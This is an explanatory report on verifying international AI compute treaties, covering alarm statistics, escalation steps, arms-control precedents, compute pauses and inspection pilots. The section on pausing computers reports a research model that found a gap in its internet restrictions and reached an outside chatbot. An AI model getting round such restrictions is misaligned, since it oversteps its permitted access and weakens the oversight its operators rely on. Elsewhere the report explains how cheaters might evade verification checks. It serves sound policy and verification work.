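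Repeating the calculation can also reveal an error on the Verifier's own trusted cluster, because the mismatch should disappear at the second attempt. It can't distinguish an error in the Prover's original run from an invented record, because either would produce the same mismatch every time. Even a single bad segment among thousands of good ones is ambiguous, because it could be an error or the join between two unrelated training runs.

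Unexplained power use often has an ordinary cause, such as slow code. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could help the Prover speed up its code. If the unexplained use then disappears, slow code was probably the reason, although the Prover might instead have stopped a hidden job. However, the Verifier would be giving technology to a rival.

Rewards for tips may tempt employees to invent allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the claim. Employees can also provide useful information without knowing about any violation. For example, an engineer might mention that her team used 2,000 chips in May, although the Declaration lists 500. Inspectors can decide whom to interview next based on the type of violation they suspect. Secret work in a known data centre would probably involve the people who run the cluster, while a hidden site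 would also involve builders, equipment suppliers and accountants.

### How likely is an alarm to be real?

If violations are rare, most alarms will be false even when the test is good. Suppose one check in 100,000 involves a real violation. An automated test catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest cases. Flagged cases go to a second, independent test, which catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest cases. Inspectors then visit the cases both tests flag, and they confirm 80% of real violations and wrongly confirm 2% of honest cases. The table shows what happens to ten million checks at these illustrative rates.

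| Stage | Real violations still flagged | Honest cases still flagged | Chance that a flagged case is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the automated test | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second test | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| After the inspection | 65 | 2 | 97% |

Each positive result multiplies the odds of a violation by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The three multipliers are 900, 90 and 40, so the automated test provides the most information. But a government that acted on a positive automated result alone would still be wrong more than 99% of the time.

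Waiting for all three results also means missing 35 of the 100 real violations. Inspectors clear 114 of the 181 cases they visit, and about 16 of those 114 are real violations. A site that passes such an inspection therefore has a 14% chance of being in breach, far more than a site that nobody flagged.

Ten million checks is a realistic number. A thousand site meters that each gave a result every five minutes would reach it in 35 days and raise about 290 alarms a day, twice the number of events that the test-ban software lists. The second test would therefore have to be automatic too.

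The estimated chance of a violation depends heavily on how common violations would be, which nobody knows. If only one check in a million involved a violation, the chance would be 7.5% after the second test, instead of 45%, and 76% after the inspection. At one in 10,000, the figures would be 89% and 99.7%. Two governments could therefore reasonably disagree about the same inspection report if one of them trusted the Prover less from the start.

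The calculation also assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes. Suppose that half of the first test's false alarms come from a faulty calibration that the second test shares. About 5,050 honest cases would then remain after the second test, instead of 100, and the chance that a flagged case was real would be 1.6%. A positive inspection would raise that chance to only 39%. A shared weakness can also let a violation past both tests, as with two checks that use the same signature method.

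When the evidence is ambiguous, it helps to use checks that work in different ways, such as a power meter, a network log and an interview. People can also pass on one another's mistakes. An inspector who knows that a program has flagged a site may mistake an ordinary cable for evidence of a violation, so it may be better to send some teams to unflagged sites as well, without telling them which sites were flagged.

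### Five steps, from a question to a penalty

Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, roughly in order of severity. They do not say who would authorise most of them, so the second column gives a plausible suggestion for who could authorise each one.

| Step | Who could authorise it | Cost | What it can resolve | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The Verifier's analysts | Staff time | Clerical errors, repairs, misread rules | The Prover stalls, or the Verifier fishes for secrets |
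| Focused investigation | The Verifier, within an agreed quota | More tests, interviews and disruption | Whether the anomaly is isolated | The Verifier harasses a rival's best laboratory |
| More intrusive access | Both sides, case by case | Possible loss of secrets | What the code or data was for | Spying, or a tour of harmless parts only |
| Precautionary pause | The Verifier, under rules agreed in advance | Idle chips and lost time | Whether a violation is continuing on declared chips | The Verifier slows down a competitor |
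| Partial penalty | The governments that enforce the treaty | Damage to trust and trade | No factual question, but it discourages repeated borderline cases | Governments punish an honest Prover |

A request for clarification works best if the two sides already have somewhere to discuss it. Baker and colleagues quote a 1985 arms-control study describing a permanent consultative commission of experts as perhaps the most important form of cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up under their 1972 treaty on missile defence. Such a commission can meet in private, so a state can correct a mistake without admitting it publicly. However, a state that is cheating can also use the discussions to delay while appearing to cooperate.

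In a focused investigation, the Verifier uses its normal methods more intensively on one site, team or period. For example, it might re-run ten times as many segments as usual from a suspicious month. The IAEA responds to some unclear findings by remeasuring a plant's whole nuclear inventory, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see the expense as useful because it gives the Prover a reason to keep good records.

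The Prover should not be able to decide how far the investigation goes. After OpenAI failed to contain its AI models in July 2026, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, audited the incident. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, says that OpenAI dictated the terms and released data from only one week of the incident. Under a treaty, the Verifier would need the right to extend the period under review if the first week's data raised new questions.

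Access can also become more intrusive in stages. A compliance test that normally outputs one bit could output a few more, though Baker and colleagues warn that a few kilobytes might be enough to leak an algorithm. The Prover's own engineers could check the Declaration by hand first, since they already know the secrets. The Verifier's staff would read the code themselves only in a serious dispute, and under restrictions like those on human Assessors.

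Partial penalties are meant for a state that commits many small violations, each too unclear to prove. The enforcing governments could impose part of the normal penalty, or impose the full penalty with a certain probability. The problem is that, in the table of ten million checks, a penalty after the second test would fall on 100 honest Provers as well as 81 violators.

The Verifier could instead keep a record of unresolved findings about each site. If each finding were three times as likely at a cheating site as at an honest one, ten of them would multiply the odds of a violation by about 59,000. A Verifier that closed every case separately would throw this evidence away. However, one faulty meter could produce all ten findings, so the Verifier would have to replace the meter before combining them.

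### When human reviewers got it wrong

On 16 August 1997, a tremor occurred under the Kara Sea, near Russia's nuclear test site on the island of Novaya Zemlya. Within about an hour, computers at a monitoring centre in Virginia had placed it more than 60 miles from the island and ruled out the test site as its location, according to *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997).

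American analysts had other grounds for suspicion. Satellite photographs showed test equipment going into the ground on the island, and the tremor came almost exactly at 5 a.m., and the Russians liked to test on the hour. A committee of about ten specialists discarded the signals from Russia and Sweden because it considered those sensors badly calibrated. It concluded that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The CIA's alert of 18 August left out this uncertainty and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test. Washington summoned the Russian ambassador to complain.

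Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the tremor was at sea, but the committee took about two weeks from the event to start changing its position. Washington took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). On 4 November, the CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) reported an expert panel's conclusion that the tremor was almost certainly unrelated to the work on the island and was not nuclear. The panel could not tell whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

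*Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, a 1997 commentary in *Nature*, praised the technical systems and criticised the US agencies, whose analysts had treated two unrelated events as if each confirmed the other. Both events were real. The panel agreed that Russia had been carrying out weapons-related experiments on the island that week, though Russia said they involved no nuclear fission. The United States was badly placed to demand a visit because it had done similar experiments in Nevada that summer and had refused to let foreign observers watch.

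An AI Verifier could guard against a repeat by sending the original automated result along with any report that changes it, and by requiring analysts to record why they discarded data. Neither step would have removed the suspicion, but policymakers would have seen that the automated result conflicted with the alert.

Some signals stay ambiguous for years. In February 2026 a US official, Christopher Yeaw, said a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nor test site in June 2020 was an explosion of the kind a nuclear test would produce. China denied it. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, the test-ban organisation said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, which were far too weak for it to determine the cause from this data alone. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist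 Ivan Kitov (2026) writes that either the network was not sensitive enough to detect a test, the data centre missed it, or there was no test.

In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, by contrast, the physical evidence was good from the start. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed large early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards. In July 1983 an American satellite detected a ten-storey radar under construction in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space.

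In 1987, three US congressmen and their advisers spent four hours at the site, took about 1,000 photographs and announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*, 1987). They had found a shoddy, unfinished building that was unlikely ever to be useful for missile defence. But the treaty restricted where a radar stood and which way it faced, and satellites had already shown both. In an internal note the previous December, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev (1986) had conceded that the antenna's direction contradicted the treaty.

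The consultative commission couldn't settle the matter either. The American representative raised the issue of the radar there after the satellite detected it, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The two sides then began to bargain. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, offering to dismantle the radar if both sides agreed not to leave the treaty for a set period. He also asked that Soviet experts be allowed to visit American sites in Greenland and on Shemya Island.

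By August 1988 the United States had been pressing its case for more than five years. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the US government threatened to declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify a legal response. It also ruled out a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar existed. Shevardnadze admitted the violation in October 1989 and said removing the radar would open the way to that treaty, so the American refusal to sign probably did more than further evidence could have.

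Shevardnadze also implied that the Soviet military had misled civilian leaders about the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The same could happen with AI, because a foreign ministry may know little about what a company or military laboratory is training. Its answer to a request for clarification could be sincere but wrong, so the commission should include people who can check the records themselves.

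### When the suspected state controls access

In the late 1990s, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ni (also spelled Geumchang-ri). Satellites had shown tunnels and pipelines, and the military construction crew had also built the country's main nuclear complex at Yongbyon, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. North Korea at first asked for $300 million to let Americans in.

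The United States and North Korea needed four rounds of talks to arrange a visit to a suspect site. In March 1999 North Korea accepted an American project to improve its potato harvest, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. It also received large amounts of food aid, which the U.S. government insisted was purely humanitarian but critics suspected was payment for access.

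Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site in May. They measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, and walked through them several times by routes they chose. They found bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, as Rubin (1999) reported in *Report on the US Visit to the Site at Kumchang-ni*. The State Department concluded that the site did not "at present" violate North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States. The tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor but could hold one after substantial changes, according to FAS's *Kumchangni*.

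Sceptics pointed to satellite images of vehicles and people at the site before the visit, and asked whether North Korea had removed something, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. A reactor would have left foundations and pipes, so the bare rock makes it unlikely that one was removed. The agreement allowed further visits, and a second team confirmed the findings a year later. An empty server hall would be much less reassuring, because its owner could have removed the chips in days.

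In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples at Yongbyon, North Korea, that did not fit the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites that seemed to contain nuclear waste. North Korea called them military sites and kept the inspectors out. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council.

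The special inspection never took place. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze of North Korea's plutonium programme that postponed the full accounting, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The technical work had succeeded, since the samples showed that the declaration was wrong. But no government was willing to force North Korea to allow the inspection, and the IAEA could not. The freeze did at least stop the known reactor from making more plutonium for several years, which matters if the alternative was an unrestricted programme.

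### What a refusal implies

Baker and colleagues suggest that governments presume a violation when a state won't cooperate. This is reasonable only if honest states seldom refuse. For a case that has failed both automated tests and has a 45% chance of being a real violation, a refusal raises that chance to 71% if 90% of violators and 30% of honest states would refuse an inspection. If only 2% of honest states would refuse, the chance rises to 97%.

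The Verifier can make refusals more informative by asking for something an honest state can accept. An innocent military laboratory has a good reason to refuse to show all its training code, but not to refuse to let an agreed program check one file in a Neutral data centre. The treaty could also let a Prover offer another way of answering the same question, with a deadline after which failing to answer counts as a breach of procedure.

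### Automatic triggers, votes and deadlines

Under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to vote for an on-site inspection, so 22 members friendly to the accused state could block one by abstaining. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours, so the accused state would need 31 votes on its side. But accusing another state is politically risky even when the procedure is easy, and no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

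An automatic trigger avoids that drawback. But at the rates in the example above, automatic inspections after two positive tests would mean about five visits a day across a thousand sites, more than half of them to honest Provers. The parties could raise the threshold or add another cheap test before an inspection. A Prover might also set off alarms on purpose with harmless activity until the Verifier stopped taking them seriously. Charging a site for investigations above a normal number would discourage this.

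Votes make more sense for steps that burden the inspected country more, such as access to code or a long pause. They would do little in a treaty between two rivals, where each side would vote for itself. Such a treaty could instead give each side a fixed number of inspections a year that the other may not refuse, as the United States and the Soviet Union discussed in 1963. A neutral panel could rule on requests beyond the quota.

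Deadlines are necessary partly because evidence disappears. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might protect privacy by storing the data needed for checks for only a few days, especially if nothing looks wrong. In that case, an alarm should automatically stop the deletion of the relevant records, before anyone has decided what the alarm means. Keeping the records would be cheap, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' requests adds only about 0.01% to the cost of processing them.

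The test-ban treaty's council would have 96 hours to decide on an inspection request, and inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request. That is fast by diplomatic standards, but in six days a site with 100,000 fast chips could perform about a fifth of a training run of 10^26 operations. The United States took 80 days to publish its conclusions about the Kara Sea seismic event and six years to get an admission about the Krasnoyarsk radar.

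### Pausing the computers during a dispute

A precautionary pause allows time for the slower parts of the process. Baker and colleagues would reserve it for extreme cases, in which the Verifier could demand that the Prover switch off some or all of its AI clusters during an investigation.

The technical part of stopping a job can be very quick. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that must authorise every request for a model's output from a research job. It ends a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and if the system itself fails, it blocks all requests (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Blocking output can halt reinforcement learning but presumably not pretraining, which doesn't depend on requests for output.

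The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring program has decided to stop the job. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a rule for the most serious alerts. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The following month, a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically, staff were unsure whether it should have, and it continued for about two and a half hours until someone shut it down by hand, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

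This happened inside one company, where nobody had to accuse a foreign government. Two rival states would also have to agree on whether the alarm was serious, which chips to stop and for how long. If they negotiate these points only after the alarm, the pause could take weeks to arrange.

They could instead copy OpenAI's August rule and make a short pause the default unless the Prover can explain the finding in time. If two positive tests automatically stopped a site with 10,000 chips for 48 hours, each pause would waste about $960,000 of computing at the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100. With a thousand such sites and the false-alarm rates in the example, honest Provers would lose about $1 billion a year, or 0.6% of what their chips could earn in rent. Compensating them from a common fund would be affordable, but the lost time would be harder to make up for if a company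 was racing a competitor.

A complete pause is also unusually easy to verify, because a site with its AI chips switched off uses far less power. But it would cut off everyone who relies on the site's services, which might include hospitals. Stopping only the training would be less harmful, but the Verifier would have to distinguish training from inference, possibly with the same sensors whose readings started the dispute. Neither kind of pause would affect hidden sites or a finished model that the Prover has already copied elsewhere.

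A state could demand pauses just to hold back a rival. One protection is to require the state that demands a pause to switch off a similar amount of its own computing until the pause ends. About twice as much computing would then be switched off, but neither side would gain a lead from a false accusation.

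## How would a combined inspection system work, and how much of it exists?

Alarms and disputes should be rare. Most of the time, a verification system would do routine work, such as recording traffic, resealing repaired servers and reviewing plans for new projects.

Suppose a treaty prohibits starting a training run of more than 10^25 operations without prior approval. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which include approval by an authority before training starts. A site with 10,000 fast chips could perform 10^25 operations in 29 days, so the Verifier would have to notice an unapproved run within weeks.

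### Who does what

The table gives one reasonable way to divide the work under this rule.

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to approve a training plan | People | The plan is short, and its purpose is a matter of judgement |
| Check the plan's code and data | Both | A program can scan everything, and an Assessor can read the short files and anything the program flags |
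| Count the chips and trace the cables when a site joins | People | Somebody has to confirm that the instruments cover the whole building |
| Record network traffic and power use | Machines | The work never stops, and a device can send out hashes without revealing the data |
| Reseal servers after repairs | People, with cameras | Repairs are irregular and need hands |
| Re-run samples of the declared work | Machines | A program can compare results exactly |
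| Add up the chip time | Machines | This is arithmetic once both sides have agreed on the formula |
| Test the finished model | Both | People choose the tests, and an agreed program runs them |
| Interview employees | People | An interviewer can follow up a strange answer |
| Look for undeclared sites | Both | Programs search images and sales records, and inspectors visit the likely places |
| Sign the monthly finding | People | Governments need a named official who can answer for it |

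An approval could be a signed document or a digital key that unlocks the chips. Harack and colleagues discuss hardware that stays locked until it receives a signed plan, although no reliable licensing system for chips exists yet. If the Prover issues the keys while the Verifier watches, the Prover can leave the treaty and keep all its chips running. If the Verifier issues them, it could shut down a rival's chips for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

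The two sides could also divide the key among several parties. If all of them had to agree, each would have a veto, and an attacker could block every future licence by destroying one part of the key. A voting rule such as three out of five would avoid this, but the Prover could then lose a vote about its own computers.

### An ordinary month

A hypothetical site has 10,000 chips. The Prover has approval for a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which will occupy 6,000 chips for 58 days. Another 3,500 chips process users' requests, and 500 are spare or under repair.

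Most of the human judgement comes before the run starts. Assessors read the plan and ask why the project needs its data, while programs check that the training code has the required structure. Once both sides have approved the plan, the Prover makes a Commitment to it.

During the month, the network tap sends hashes of the traffic to the Verifier, and power meters take readings. The approved run produces the same regular rhythm in power use that the meters are meant to detect in a secret run, so the 3,500 inference chips need a separate power cable with its own meter. In the simulations described earlier, site meters raised false alarms at roughly one in a thousand honest sites per day. At that rate, this site has a 97% chance of no false alarms in 30 days, and a system of a thousand sites would have about one a day.

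Inspectors spend much of their time dealing with repairs, because they have to reseal every server that technicians open. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, training on the 6,000 chips would be interrupted about 85 times in the month. The inspectors also choose 299 chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the Declaration.

At the end of the month, a program picks segments of the training run to repeat. If the Prover has divided the month's work into 10,000 segments of about four minutes each, repeating 299 of them means redoing 3% of the work, which would keep about 180 trusted chips busy for a month. With 1,000 longer segments, repeating 299 would mean redoing 30%. The treaty should therefore specify how often the Prover saves a copy of the model, since that determines the length of the segments.

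In compute accounting, the Verifier then compares the declared work with the chip time available. The 500 spare chips account for 15,000 chip-days a month. Even if they were all secretly training a model, they would perform about 5 × 10^23 operations a month and need 19 months to reach the limit. An error in measuring the other chips matters more. If the Verifier's estimate of the site's total computing could be wrong by 10%, the Prover could hide about 10^24 operations a month and reach the limit in ten months. The Verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained amounts over time instead of assessing each month separately.

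The final report might fill a page. It would record that the chips were present, the repeated samples matched and the totals agreed within the permitted margin. An official would read it, ask about anything odd and sign it.

### Three designs for a whole system

The Oxford scheme, by Harack and colleagues, relies mainly on hardware. Confidential computing or network taps produce Commitments in the Prover's data centres, and a Neutral data centre later tests the real data. The two methods could run in parallel, so that a flaw in a chip maker's security would not defeat the taps. Inspectors examine the equipment, and Assessors step in when an automated test is unclear or nobody has written one yet. Harack and colleagues think evidence from employees is too unreliable to support an agreement on its own, but they value it as a second source that states could organise quickly.

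Baker and colleagues give people a larger role. Each of their three human layers is meant to help with every part of the problem, from false declarations to hidden sites. These layers would still work if a widely used chip turned out to have a serious flaw. However, the whistleblower programme and the interviews would rely on much of the same workforce, so a government that intimidated its engineers could weaken both at once.

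Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research. They recommended giving inspectors more access in the meantime. Locating chips is an example. A chip could one day prove its position by replying to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second shows that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. But if someone extracts the chip's secret key, another machine can reply in its place. Inspectors can avoid the problem by counting the chips and installing cameras, as long as the Prover lets them in.

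This works well for rules about things inspectors can see, but badly for rules about the contents of a computation. Compliance with the prior-approval rule can be made partly visible, though. Inspectors could keep the chips in small groups with slow connections between them, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, and allow the fast cables only after an approval, although this would make legitimate services somewhat worse. For hardware that nobody can verify, Koopmanschap and Barten describe the cruder fallback of switching it off and checking that it stays off.

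The three designs differ most on how soon each part could be ready.

| Part | Oxford scheme | Six layers | More access for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from employees | Quick to set up, but unreliable alone | Nearly ready, with unclear effectiveness | Likely to be effective |
| Security features in today's chips | Could spread quickly on some leading chips | Severe security problems, and some chips may need replacing | Simple versions soon, but perhaps not safe against a state |
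| Devices attached outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused work | Easy to evade until research advances | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Trusted place to re-run or test work | Construction could begin now, with security problems unsolved | Small trusted clusters still to be built | Difficult, so work must start early |

The estimate of several months for outside devices looks too optimistic for anything beyond a demonstration. Harack and colleagues themselves say the cost and time of using network taps at scale are unknown. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists some open engineering questions. Splitting the light in a fibre weakens the signal, so some links may need amplifiers, and nobody knows whether factories could make enough of the equipment in time.

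*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a newer design that is meant to avoid the hardest hardware problem, building a fast chip that both sides trust. The design separates the powerful computers that re-run work from the simple devices that hash data, compare results and control what information may leave. Only the simple devices have to be very secure. The powerful computers sit in a facility with no outside connection, where they can do little harm if someone has tampered with them. The design still depends on network taps to collect the evidence.

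### Why AI-enabled weapons are harder to check

A data centre stays in one place, and its owner can let inspectors seal the racks without revealing much. A drone or missile moves, carries its own computer, and has a design its owner wants to keep secret. This is why Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on such weapons to remain "limited" even after five years of serious work.

The life of an AI-enabled weapon can be divided into three stages: developing the model, installing it in the weapon, and using the weapon. Models are developed in data centres, so the usual data-centre checks apply. The evidence is much weaker for installation and use.

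An inspector could study a weapon's wiring to confirm that its computer has no way to fire it. But almost any design detail the inspector saw could help an enemy build a countermeasure. The owner could also change the wiring later, or let an automated system somewhere else send the order to fire. Banning the weapon's own computer from firing it would still have some effect in that last case, because the weapon would depend on a radio link that an enemy could jam.

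The owner could instead show that the weapon has too little processing power, memory or electricity to act fully on its own. But doing so also reveals the design, and better software may reduce the computing that an autonomous weapon needs.

Rules about a weapon's AI model face what Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. A weapon that passes an inspection on Monday can receive a different model on Tuesday. One possible remedy is loading the approved model in a building that both sides watch. The weapon would encrypt the model with a key that exists only inside its own hardware, and the inspectors would record a hash of the encrypted model. They could later check the hash in a sample of weapons, or even in battlefield wreckage. The necessary hardware does not exist, and Harack and colleagues guess that it would take several years to develop, if it is feasible at all. Weapons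 would also have to return to the building often if their software were updated frequently.

Checks on how a state used its weapons need less new technology. Each weapon would keep a log and produce Commitments, which the owner could combine into one daily Commitment for the whole fleet to hide the number of weapons. Years later, perhaps after a war, the owner would bring the logs to a neutral facility, where the Verifier could check whether a person had approved an attack. A rule that no major military operation should start without human involvement, like the one Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, would need this kind of evidence. However, a weapon on patrol for months might not have room for all its data. The laws of war are also very hard to turn into a program that could check the logs, and if people read the logs instead, they will learn about the owner's operations and equipment.

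Two states could also test some weapons together on a firing range. Observers would see whether a weapon waited for a human order, but only with the software it ran that day. Joint tests might be more useful for finding accidental faults, which both sides want to avoid, than for catching deliberate cheating.

The main obstacle is therefore political. The methods that need the least new technology tend to reveal the most about the weapon or its use. Reviewers of the Oxford report noted that international talks have moved towards softer measures, in which each state publishes its own procedures and interprets the rules for itself. Other states can see very little of how each state does this.

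### What exists in 2026

In April, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term, in need of research, and speculative. Cloud companies' billing records are deployable now. They show how many chips a customer used, for how long and how those chips were connected, but they don't cover a company's private data centres. Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing are near-term, since a customer can still divide its work among several providers. Counting operations inside the chip needs research. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. He adds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported computing figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

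Ansari argues that tampering with equipment only has to leave evidence that an inspector can find, which may be easier to achieve than making the equipment impossible to tamper with. The IAEA uses the same standard for its seals.

In their July comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten consider which checks would fail first if dangerous models needed less and less computing power. They think the search for hidden chips would fail first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. They expect that monitoring registered chips and tracking new ones would keep working. They examine only technical feasibility, so a check they consider workable might still be unacceptable to governments.

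Several of the instruments have passed limited tests, but nobody has yet shown that they work together against a determined opponent.

| Part | What researchers have demonstrated | What is planned or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Current sensor | Detection of hidden training on single chips | Tests on many chips doing varied work |
| Site power meter | Detection in simulated power readings | Measurements at a real site |
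| Network tap | A software simulation, far slower than a real link | A working device at full speed |
| Re-execution | Exact repetition in many inference systems | A complete pilot under attack |
| Memory wipe | A trial on a very small computer | A trial on a full data-centre server |
| Neutral data centre | Confidential safety tests in a pilot project | A site that two rival states guard together |

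Two companies are trying to build complete pilots. One is Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, England. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes how the firm is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips so that it can re-run samples of the chips' work. Amodo has published plans for this pilot and test results for one supporting tool, the memory wipe.

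A memory wipe shows that a computer is not hiding a model or the results of undeclared work. The Prover fills the whole memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the Verifier supplies. The Verifier then asks for the numbers at random places in memory. A cheater might keep a secret in part of the memory and recalculate the missing numbers when asked, so each answer has a time limit of a thousandth of a second. samdorey calculates in *Memory Wipes* that the test machine's main processor could do about 40,900 steps in that time, but recalculating a missing number would take at least 65,536.

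The engineers ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, and overwrote more than 95% of its working memory and all of an attached disk. They also measured the speed of the calculations on a server with H200 chips. From these figures, they estimate that wiping the working memory of one unit of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Wiping its disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply during long writes. An earlier version of these estimates was wrong because it left out part of the security requirement. If the current estimates are right, a wipe would be practical during maintenance but too slow for daily use on machines with large disks.

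Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100 chips each, in a government-funded research institute. The system is meant to verify where the chips are, how they are being used and which model is loaded. A separate circuit board checks each server at startup and signs its power readings, while a special network card limits and records traffic. Another computer compares this data with a signed list of jobs and issues a receipt.

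The testing arrangement is more unusual than the equipment. The institute decides how to attack the system, and Lucid doesn't see the plan in advance. The two must agree on publication rules before testing begins, and they will publish failures as well as successes. This would help with the main weakness of most current evidence, which is that the same people usually design both a check and the attempts to evade it.

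Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10%. That would be good progress, but in the example above a 10% error could hide a full forbidden run in ten months. Lucid also wants to detect any unauthorised move of the chips and repair every serious flaw the attackers find. The announcement contains no results. Amodo says the testbed is already operating, while Lucid describes the project as just starting and asks for suggestions about what to test. If the project started in mid-2026, it should finish around the end of 2027.

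Lucid says the system will not be fit for a treaty. Nobody has worked out how to scale from 16 chips to 100,000, and the project provides no information about chips that lack its equipment. Lucid also cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that physical security, audits and the security of the servers that re-run work were all behind schedule.

### Staff, cost and the order of introduction

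*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (tomsmilton, August 2026) estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on international AI verification, and that total spending on technical research in the field is below £15 million. The writer runs Amodo and is asking the British government to invest, so he has an interest in showing that a small investment would make a large difference. Even if the true figures were several times higher, they would be very small for a technology that two superpowers are supposed to rely on.

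Running the system would cost far more than the research on it has, but little compared with the computers. At the site with 10,000 chips, keeping two inspectors on duty day and night would take about ten people, or $2 million a year assuming each costs $200,000. Renting 180 chips for re-execution at $2 an hour each would add about $3 million a year. The total is roughly 3% of the $175 million a year it would cost to rent the site's own chips. The instruments, the Neutral data centre and any slowdown of the Prover's work would be extra.

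Recruiting enough inspectors would be harder than funding them. A hundred such sites would need about 1,000 inspectors, while the IAEA has a core group of about 275 for the whole world. States that want inspectors to do what instruments still in development cannot yet do will have to begin with the largest sites.

Tracking new chips should start even earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company does almost all advanced chip manufacturing, three companies make the special memory that AI chips use, and one company makes the most advanced chip-making machines. If every new chip goes into a register, the Verifier only has to search for chips that existed before the agreement. Ansari warns that production may not stay this concentrated for much longer than it would take to develop the missing hardware.

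States can also test some checks before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using them first to enforce export controls, since governments already want to know where their chips have gone. Britain carried out mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites around 1988–1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets, and tomsmilton suggests doing the same in British data centres. The UK AI Security Institute could act as the cheating party and try to disguise forbidden work.

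Inspectors, cameras and interviews could then begin at the largest sites, where connections between groups of chips would be kept slow unless someone had approved a large run. Site power meters and the first network taps could follow. nacicankaya recommends installing taps first at sites that do only inference, where less data crosses the cables. Once the instruments at a site had worked well for about a year, most of its permanent inspectors could move to another site.

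A neutral data centre could start with low-sensitivity models and take on secret ones as its security improved. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could also move some of their ordinary computing into neutral territory in small, equal steps. A state that left the agreement would risk losing those chips, so each step would give both sides more reason to stay.
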